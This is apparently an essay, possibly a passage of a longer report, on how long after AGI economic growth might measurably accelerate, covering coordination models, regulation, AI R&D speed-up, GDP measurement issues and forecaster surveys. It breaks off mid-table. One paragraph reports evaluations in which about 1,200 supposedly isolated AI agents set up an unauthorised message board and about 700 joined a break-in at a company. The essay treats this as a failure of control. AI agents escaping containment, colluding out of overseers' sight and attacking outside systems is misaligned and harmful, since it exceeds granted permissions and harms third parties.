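Even AI that can do whole jobs may not be able to run a company. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish competence (skill at particular kinds of work) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). They use this distinction to explain why AI has advanced so quickly with so little effect on the economy.

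In their illustrative model, output per worker in a firm with m workers is

**competence × e^(1.75 · m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1),**

where c is the average coordination of the firm's members. The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The third is the cost of keeping more people informed and aligned. When c is below one, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 members. When c is above one, a larger firm is always more productive.

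Better competence raises output per worker at every size but leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination raises the best size. The formula gives the following values for firms made up only of AI copies:

| Coordination (c) | Best number of copies | Output per copy, as a multiple of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
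| 1.04 | no limit | 10 with a million copies |

Imas and colleagues give people an average coordination of about 0.78. They call AI "minimal AGI" when it at least matches the average person in both competence and coordination but does not beat the best person at every task. In their example, introducing minimal AGI cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, but all 14 people keep their jobs. The human teams survive because they combine people with different strengths, while every copy of an AI has the same weaknesses. AI must still cross the second threshold, a coordination of one, before a single giant AI firm can take over the largest markets.

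One reason AGI might arrive before the economy changes much is that AI could match people at every cognitive task, including management, and still run into the limits that keep human firms small.

But crossing the threshold changes market structure more sharply than output. At a coordination of 1.04, increasing a firm from one thousand copies to one million raises output per copy by only about a third. AI can also add to growth without crossing the threshold, since many small AI firms can produce a great deal. The model contains no dates, and Imas and colleagues stress that its results are scenarios, not forecasts.

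Some evidence suggests that today's AI coordinates badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. They also describe cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had not done the work they were given, so this counts as a failure of control. But it also suggests that large groups of agents can already act together, so the second threshold may be closer than the other tests imply.

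### Regulation

Laws can keep AI out of work that it does well. Yudkowsky points out that AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from testing and approval. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until that December, even though governments and companies were trying to move as fast as they could.

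*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a forum post, raises the possibility that very strong AI tools will make few people richer because governments block innovation in areas such as housing and medicine. Another post, *why i think ai take off is relatively slow*, argues that a large part of US output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, such as universities, and that these will be slow to use AI well. The Baumol effect would also increase these sectors' share of spending.

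Resistance in slow-growing sectors is a modest obstacle to total growth of 5 percent a year but a serious one to growth of 30 percent. If these sectors make up 40 percent of the economy and keep growing at 2 percent a year, the other 60 percent must grow at 7 percent for total growth to reach 5 percent. It must grow at 24 percent for total growth of 15 percent, and at 49 percent for total growth of 30 percent.

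Regulatory delays have no typical length. A government can suspend a rule within weeks or keep it for decades, and some rules may never change. Forecasters should therefore allow for both a lag of several years and some chance that regulation keeps growth from ever passing a high threshold.

### Chips, power and factories

AI needs equipment before it can do much of the world's work. A new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build. For AI to do physical work, people also have to design and test robots and build factories to make them. Kokotajlo thinks steps like these could delay AI's effect on world output by several years.

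The lead already includes most of this time. Only avoidable delays add to the lag, such as a year spent waiting for permission to connect a finished data centre to the grid.

If investors expect AGI, they may build many of the chips and power stations before it arrives, although robots are less likely to be ready in large numbers.

### Whether better AI shortens its own lag

Some of these delays should shrink as AI improves. A "drop-in" worker is AI that could start at a firm the way a new remote employee does, by joining the company's email and chat, reading the manuals and asking questions. The firm would not have to redesign its procedures first, and the AI could help redesign them later. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies staffed entirely by AI, without having to reorganise old ones.

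The two routes can unfold very differently, as an example in Imas and colleagues shows. When AI improves inside mixed firms, the number of specialists falls gradually from 4.58 to zero. When AI-only firms compete with human-only firms, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. The AI firms then become cheaper, and specialist employment drops to zero at once. In a real economy customers would take time to switch, but the second route does not depend on existing firms changing how they work.

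The prospect of drop-in workers can also make firms slower to adopt today's AI. Suppose that fitting it into a firm takes 12 months, while a drop-in worker will be available in 18 months and take two months to settle in. A firm that starts today gains only eight months of use, from month 12 to month 20. If fitting the AI in costs more than those eight months are worth, the firm is better off waiting. If many firms reason this way, AGI arrives before anyone has made full use of earlier AI.

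A long lag for early AI does not imply an equally long gap after AGI. Whichever is ready first, early AI or AGI, sets the date of the acceleration:

**gap = the smaller of (lag of early AI − lead) and (lag of AGI itself).**

Suppose early AI arrives three years before AGI. If early AI takes two years to spread, growth passes the threshold one year before AGI arrives. If early AI would take eight years but AGI takes only one, growth passes the threshold one year after AGI arrives, rather than the five it would take with early AI alone. If AGI also takes eight years, because the obstacles are laws and customers' trust, the delay is the full five years. The delay after AGI arrives therefore can't be longer than the time AGI takes to have its own effect on growth.

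Drop-in workers would save the most time on reorganisation. They could speed up construction by helping with planning and design, but concrete would still need time to set and machines would still have to be made. They might also help officials handle applications faster, but laws that reserve certain jobs for people would still apply. A lag of a year or less between AGI's arrival and its wide use is plausible in software and other online work, but much less plausible in health care, housing or the economy as a whole.

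### AI research may speed up first

AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it. They know the technology better than any other firm and need no outside permission to use it on their own code and experiments. If AI speeds up AI research while other industries are still reorganising to use it, AGI will arrive sooner without those industries adopting AI any faster.

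This can reverse the order. Suppose the lead is three years at the old pace of research and the lag is two years, so growth comes first by one year. If AI research then doubles in speed while firms adopt AI as quickly as before, the lead falls to a year and a half, and AGI comes first by half a year.

AI could take over all the work of AI researchers without any visible change in economic growth. If 10,000 researchers cost a million dollars each per year, their total cost is 10 billion dollars, or about 0.01 percent of world output.

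The best current evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the assessment's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

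The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tests mostly involve work that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

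In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

First, AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If both used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

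Second, research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work four to nine times as fast to make discoveries two to three times as fast.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Cotra therefore puts the present speed-up at very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Both figures are shaky because Cotra's depends on a simple model and the staff's on their impressions of their own work. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

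It is still unclear whether this acceleration will compound. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Chan and Huamani also quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this may change soon. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate, whether observed or expected. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

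The strongest models may also stay inside the companies for some time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and makes the acceleration much clearer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. If AGI first exists as an internal model, the time before its release adds to the lag before everyone else can use it.

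AI companies have a strong reason to sell access to their models, because revenue pays for the chips that train the next model. They cannot easily keep every useful system to themselves for years unless a government or very patient investors support them. But chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. As AI gets better at research, a company may keep more of its computing power for its own use, leaving less for the wider economy.

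AGI is therefore most likely to arrive before growth accelerates if it arrives soon. If AGI is easy to build, Davidson's results imply that growth reaches 5 percent only four to five years before AGI arrives, and 30 percent a little over one year before. A two-year lag in adopting AI would then put AGI ahead of 30 percent growth, but the lag would have to exceed four years to put AGI ahead of 5 percent growth.

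## Whether official statistics would show an acceleration, and what they show in 2026

The conversion gap ends when *measured* growth passes the threshold, so it depends on how statisticians measure output as well as on what AI does. Official figures could understate an acceleration caused by AI, or rise before AI has made anyone more productive.

### How a falling price can hide growing output

Growth statistics weight each product by its share of spending, so a product whose price falls sharply can add little to growth even as people use far more of it. Suppose people in a small economy spend 99 dollars a year on ordinary goods and 1 dollar on machine translation. Each year the amount of translation doubles and its price falls by three quarters, so spending on it halves, while everything else stays the same.

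| Year | Amount of translation (start = 1) | Spending on translation | Growth it adds to real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 cents | 0.63 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 25 cents | 0.31 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5 cents | 0.16 percent |

US statisticians would calculate the first year's growth twice. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $101, or 1 percent. At the new prices, it rises from $99.25 to $99.50, or 0.25 percent. The official figure is the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 0.63 percent.

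The amount of translation doubles every year, but each doubling adds half as much to economic growth as the one before. The shrinking contribution is correct, because as translation becomes cheap, people start using it for things they would not have paid much for, such as reading a foreign restaurant's menu.

If statisticians missed the fall in price and assumed that a translation still cost the same, they would take the drop in spending to mean that people had bought half as much, and wrongly record growth of −0.5 percent. For computers, they avoid this mistake by tracking the price of a machine with fixed characteristics. Conversable Economist notes that this price fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although few people in 2018 would have wanted the 2005 machine.

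AI is harder to measure because firms buy much of it to produce other goods and services. When a law firm pays for AI, the payment is a cost of producing legal advice, and GDP counts only the advice. Statisticians also often estimate the output of services from revenue. If AI lets the firm do the same work for half the fee, and statisticians miss the price drop, they will record a fall in output.

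### How much growth the statistics might be missing

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates US production of AI directly. It starts with the electricity that data centres use, calculates how many hours of each type of chip that electricity could power, and multiplies those hours by the chips' hourly rent. This puts spending on AI computing at 37 billion dollars in 2023, 90 billion in 2024 and 219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year, faster than spending, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

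They then adjust for quality. The lowest price for a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers have also grown longer, so Korinek and McKelvey put the effective fall at 94 percent, meaning a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI each year as the year before. Spending on answering users' requests grew about 2.4-fold, so the quality-adjusted amount grew about 39-fold. For training, they assume that better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can do every year. Their combined measure of AI output grew by roughly 2,300 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

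They also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats AI as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. For 2025 they add 110 billion dollars of training to 164 billion of AI services, then subtract 23 billion for power and staff. The result is about 250 billion dollars, which is about 0.8 percent of US GDP and similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

If all the quality gains in AI had passed straight into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The US economy grew by about 2 percent over the four quarters of 2025, so adding 4 points would have taken growth past a 5 percent threshold. Korinek and McKelvey present these adjustments as an upper bound and do not claim that the mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

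The true number is probably far lower. A model that scores much higher on a benchmark may be worth only a little more to someone who uses it to tidy up emails. The split of computing between training and answering users is also a guess, because AI companies publish little about it.

Earlier technologies raised the same worry. Economists who studied the internet and cheaper computer chips found that official figures missed some output, but too little to explain the slow productivity growth of the time. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace workers instead of only helping them. AI would then compete with human workers as well as with older models, so its price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity, which had barely affected GDP before, could then begin to raise it, perhaps abruptly.

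Measurement error matters most at low growth thresholds. In Davidson's median results, growth rises by about one percentage point a year around the 5 percent threshold and by at least eight points a year near 30 percent. If official figures understated growth by one point, they would show it passing 5 percent about a year late and 30 percent less than two months late.

### Free services, new products and revisions

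Many people use AI without paying. If someone asks a free chatbot about a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200 unless that person spends the money on something else, even though the tax return still gets done. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free answers because it starts from computing rather than sales.

Statisticians tend to add new products to price indexes late, after the steepest price falls, so measured growth comes out too low. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that the official index of telephone prices rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. For a product that makes up 1 percent of spending, an error of that size would hide only about 0.02 percentage points of GDP growth a year. The error would have to be much larger, or the product a much larger share of spending,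 to change when an acceleration appears in the statistics.

Revisions are a bigger problem for anyone relying on a single quarter's growth figure. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of second-quarter growth by 0.7 points, to 2.2 percent, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It then raised its first estimate for the third quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. President Trump alleged that the change was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The next estimate is due on 23 December.

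These revisions look larger than they are because the agency reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth of 4.3 percent at an annual rate means output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months. The 0.9-point revision changed the estimated level of output by only about 0.2 percent.

### How data centres raise GDP before AI does any work

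GDP counts spending on a data centre as investment during construction. A centre that costs 10 billion dollars can add 10 billion to GDP even if its chips later sit idle. It adds less if the builders import equipment, because GDP measures what a country produces. If 6 billion of the 10 billion pays for chips and servers from abroad, the centre adds 4 billion.

Three Federal Reserve researchers make this correction for the whole US economy. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, first add up the contributions of software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computer equipment:

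**contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × annual growth rate.**

Soto and colleagues then include exports and imports of computers and parts, with imports counting against growth. To exclude household laptops, which are unrelated to data centres, they multiply the imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods.

For example, suppose investment in computer equipment is 1 percent of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 40 percent. It then adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If computer imports are equally large and grow equally fast, and the capital-goods share is three quarters, the correction removes 0.3 points, leaving 0.1.

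Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment added noticeably to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the amount varied a lot between quarters because imports often offset much of it. The estimate is rough because official categories don't separate servers from ordinary office computers, or power lines for data centres from other power lines.

The same pattern continued in the third quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3 percent as data centres crowded it out. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the revised figures, reports that net exports took 3.2 points off growth and links this to chips and servers from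 Asia and Mexico. But that figure covers all trade, so AI equipment accounts for only part of it.

An investment boom can't keep growth high for long by itself, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing the next year. Lifting growth from 2 to 5 percent for a decade would require spending on US-made buildings and equipment to rise by about 3 percent of GDP every year, until it took up roughly an extra 30 percent of the economy.

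In the models, by contrast, growth rises because AI does work that people used to do, and it stays high while AI takes over more of that work. Investment also contributes. About half of the final year's growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario comes from additional capital, but that capital is already producing things people buy. The present boom will turn into the acceleration in the models only if the data centres do enough useful work to justify their cost.

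A forecaster should therefore decide in advance whether a building boom counts as an acceleration. Such a boom alone could push US growth past 5 percent for a quarter or two. World growth is harder to raise because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. To raise world growth from 3 to 5 percent by itself, the United States would have to grow about 8 percentage points faster than usual.

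### Growth, pay and adoption in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Gross domestic income, which measures output by adding up what people and firms earn, grew at 4.4 percent. The two measures draw largely on different records, so their agreement is good evidence that growth was strong.

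The fast growth in the third quarter of 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting change. In January 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026). Growth then dropped to 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). It recovered to 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Over these four quarters, the economy grew by only about 2.3 percent.

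Early signs suggest that growth is returning towards normal in the fourth quarter. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a forecast of 2.9 percent growth, based on incoming data. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October.

Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter. This widely quoted figure exaggerates how fast American production grew because it measures what Americans bought, including chips made abroad.

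Labour productivity, or output per hour, was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The quarterly figure came out on 5 November, before the upward revision to GDP, so it may be revised up too.

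**Labour's share of income.** The same release shows that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. Prices across the economy rose at about 2 percent, so labour's share was falling by nearly 3 percent a year. If the share started at 60 percent, it would have dropped about 0.4 percentage points in the quarter.

In task-based models, the labour share falls when machines take over work faster than their output gets cheaper. But it also falls when companies raise profit margins for other reasons, and corporate profits rose strongly in both the second and third quarters. A falling labour share therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing workers.

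Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and even faster in 2026, but it is still small relative to the economy. Korinek and McKelvey put AI services at $164 billion in 2025, about half a percent of US GDP, though they model this figure from computing costs instead of company accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

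Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, based on a Census Bureau survey. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries at about the same time, 69 percent of businesses reported using AI, according to *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* (American Action Forum). *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) reports that 55 percent of the US public used AI in August 2025.

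Much of the difference probably comes from small firms, since there are very many of them and they use AI less than large ones. How much work firms give to AI matters more for growth, however. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that use was "widespread but shallow". Similarly, the mid-2026 estimates of Korinek and colleagues together imply that AI does only about 1.4 percent of all work.

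### Whether AI explains the rise in productivity

US productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about why. Carollo and colleagues reviewed the evidence on investment, prices, jobs and productivity, mostly in June 2026. They conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before firms started using generative AI. They find some effect on people early in their careers, but small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

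The clearest effect Carollo and colleagues find is on prices. Data centres' demand for memory chips and other parts has raised the prices of those parts enough to increase overall inflation, as one would expect from a construction boom. The researchers still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

A more sceptical analysis comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth at 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. Output grew at about the same rate in both periods, but hours worked grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2022.

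CSIS thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return sooner than it did, and then gradually reduced the excess. When it compared industries, those that had kept the most extra workers later cut hours the most, while six measures of exposure to AI did not predict which industries cut hours. In a regression that included both explanations, only the earlier overstaffing predicted the cuts.

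CSIS also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series that tries to remove the effect of people and machines working harder. By that measure, total factor productivity grew 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent.

These results make it unlikely that AI started the improvement, but they are less informative about 2026. The industry comparison ends in 2024, when firms used AI much less than they do now. The explanation implies that productivity growth should slow once the extra workers have gone. The latest annual figure of 2.1 percent is a little lower than before, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

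The economist Chad Syverson makes the best case for a more hopeful reading in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. He estimates that productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He agrees that AI was probably not the only original cause, since AI investment was still small when the improvement began. But other causes could have started it, and AI could be contributing now. He argues that the longer the improvement lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important part of it.

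Syverson also compared industries, with data up to 2025. Those that use AI more had larger productivity gains on average, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since it had a large gain but uses little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. Official statistics could also be missing gains that firms have already made, because of the productivity J-curve.

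Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. He argues, in an article described by Fortune (2026), that the take-off in productivity is already visible, because the government cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune also quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who saw no sign of AI yet in employment or productivity figures, or in the profit margins of most large companies. Fewer jobs with the same output do mean higher productivity, but CSIS's explanation predicts the same thing, so the jobs figures cannot show whether Brynjolfsson or CSIS is right.

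Soto and colleagues take a position between these. Productivity is growing faster in industries more exposed to AI, but those industries' trends have been fairly steady, and a strong effect from AI should make the gap widen. They conclude that the economy was still in a "buildout phase" in July 2026. Their conclusion fits the evidence best. AI's direct effect on the economy's productivity is probably positive, but too small to separate from everything else that has changed since 2022.

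### Signs that AI is driving an acceleration

Fast growth can come from AI doing more work, from a construction boom, from recovery after a slump, or from chance. Several signs help to tell them apart:

| Sign | If AI is doing the work | If something else is the cause | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over a full year | Stays high for four quarters | One fast quarter, then a slow one: noise | About 2.3 percent |
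| Output compared with its earlier peak | Far above it | Returns to it: recovery | No recent slump to recover from |
| Growth outside AI investment, after the import correction | Rises as well | Stays normal: boom | Consumer spending strong in the third quarter, then flat in October |
| Output and hours worked | Output speeds up, whatever happens to hours | Output steady, hours slow down: firms shedding extra workers | Second pattern up to 2025 |
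| Productivity in industries that use AI most | Pulls ahead of the rest | Moves with the rest | At most a weak link |
| Productivity after removing extra effort | Rises | Flat: people and machines working harder | 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026 |
| Share of all work that AI does | Rises by several points a year | Barely changes | About 1.4 percent |

Output is a better guide than jobs to whether growth has accelerated. CSIS notes that US output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000. After the 2009 recession, productivity rose mainly because firms used fewer workers. An AI-driven acceleration might also reduce employment, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but output would still have to grow faster.

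The cause of faster growth is hardest to identify when an investment boom coincides with real gains from AI. The best test is whether output keeps growing quickly after spending on data centres levels off. It should if AI is doing valuable work. If growth instead falls back to 2 percent, that spending was probably the main cause.

Comparing output with its earlier peak matters most when the growth threshold is high. In the third quarter of 2020, US output grew at an annual rate of about 35 percent as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns, but remained below its level at the end of 2019.

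The number of quarters needed to rule out noise depends on how large the acceleration is. Since the start of 2025, quarterly US growth has had a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The average of *n* quarters then has a standard error of 1.8 ÷ √n. A common rule is to treat a change as real when it is at least two standard errors, which gives

**quarters needed = (3.6 ÷ rise in growth)².**

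With a rise of 3 points, from 2 to 5 percent, the answer is 1.4, or two full quarters. But chance could still pull the average down and hide a real change about half the time. The last column gives the number of quarters needed to detect the change about five times in six:

| Growth rises from 2 percent to | Quarters at even odds of detection | Quarters at five-in-six odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 52 | 117 |
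| 3 percent | 13 | 30 |
| 4 percent | 4 | 8 |
| 5 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 15 percent | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are approximate, because seven quarters are a small sample and growth in one quarter is not fully independent of growth in the next. They still explain much of the disagreement about 2026. Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply that AI has added only about 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points to annual productivity growth since 2024. Detecting an effect of that size would take more than a century of national growth figures, so today's figures can't distinguish a small effect from none.

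Finding the cause of an acceleration takes longer than detecting it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes output by industry about three months after a quarter ends, but CSIS had detailed industry productivity data only up to 2024. San Francisco Fed economists quoted in Fortune (2026) think an AI productivity boom might become clear only in retrospect, as the 1990s boom did.

For growth of 5 percent, a reasonable rule is to wait for four quarters of data to establish the acceleration and about four more to see whether it outlasts the investment boom. For growth of 15 percent, one or two quarters would be enough if output were already well above its earlier peak. Waiting does not lengthen the conversion gap, because economists would still date the acceleration from the year growth rose.

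## What forecasters expect about the order and the gap

Forecasters can weigh bottlenecks, delays and faulty statistics together instead of modelling each one separately. Many have predicted when AGI will arrive or how fast the economy will grow, but very few have predicted the gap between AGI's arrival and the acceleration in growth.

### A direct forecast of the gap

The Metaculus question on the gap, which uses a growth threshold of 25 percent, opened in May 2021. In July 2026, the median forecast was 3.35 years, based on 69 forecasters. By comparison, about 1,900 people had used Metaculus to forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, as of October 2026.

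It is unclear whether the median of 3.35 years means that growth comes before or after AGI. The question is how many years "before (or after)" AGI the growth will happen. Read literally, a positive number means growth comes first, but a forecaster who thinks of AGI as year zero would enter a positive number if growth came later. The resolution rule should settle this, but the available copies of the question don't include it. The median could therefore mean a conversion gap of either +3.35 or −3.35 years. If AGI arrives in 2030, growth would pass 25 percent around either 2033 or 2027.

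Forecasters are uncertain about the order, whichever order a positive gap represents. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from −1.56 to 13.9 years, according to the related Metaculus question *What will be the real world GDP* (2020). Between a quarter and a half of the probability was therefore below zero. If the probability was spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, the share was about a third, which means forecasters favoured one order over the other by only about two to one. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters also put about 11 percent of the probability on gaps of more than 50 years in one direction or the other.

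The median has stayed between 3.3 and 4 years since late 2024, despite rapid progress in AI. This stability may mean little, because the question gained only six forecasters between early 2025 and July 2026, and some earlier forecasters may never have updated their answers.

### Growth in the years after AGI

A second question is about world growth five years after AGI. The forecasts come from Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) and its later versions.

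| Date | Median annual growth | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 9.5 percent | 3.9 to 23.3 percent | 32 |
| October 2025 | 8.6 percent | 3.5 to 19.2 percent | 33 |
| October 2026 | 7.4 percent | 3.4 to 11.6 percent | 35 |

The latest median is more than twice the recent world rate and well above a 5 percent threshold. But forecasters see only a one in four chance of growth above 11.6 percent by then, and an even smaller chance of 15 percent. The top of the range has halved since June 2025, although there are so few forecasters that a handful could have caused the change.

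It is also unclear whether "average annual GDP growth" means growth in the fifth year or the average over all five. An economy that grows by 3 percent in four of the years and 25 percent in the other averages 7.1 percent, so a median of 7.4 percent does not rule out one very fast year.

Forecasters seem to expect AI to replace a lot of work before growth becomes explosive. On Metaculus, 28 people estimated that about 40 percent of the US population will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent now.

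Forecasters are more optimistic about growth over a longer period. The Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether world output will grow by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In June 2025, 174 forecasters put the chance at 58 percent. Individual forecasts varied widely. In December 2024, the median was 59 percent and the middle half ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

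These answers fit together if explosive growth usually comes between 5 and 15 years after AGI. Another forecast, listed beside Barnett's question in autumn 2024, put the first year of 30 percent growth in 2051. That is about 20 years after the latest median date for general AI, November 2030. This gap is unreliable because different people made the two forecasts, two years apart. Still, the answers to these questions suggest that forecasters expect AGI to come before 30 percent growth. They can't show how people interpreted the sign in the direct question.

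### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026. It compared 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

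Each respondent gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can complete almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
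- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

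On average, economists gave a 39 percent chance to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. Karger and colleagues then asked for forecasts of average US growth over two five-year periods, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median, with the two groups of AI experts combined. The last column gives the typical respondent's 80 percent confidence range.

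| Group | 2025–2029, no scenario | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, no scenario | 2045–2049, rapid | Range for 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
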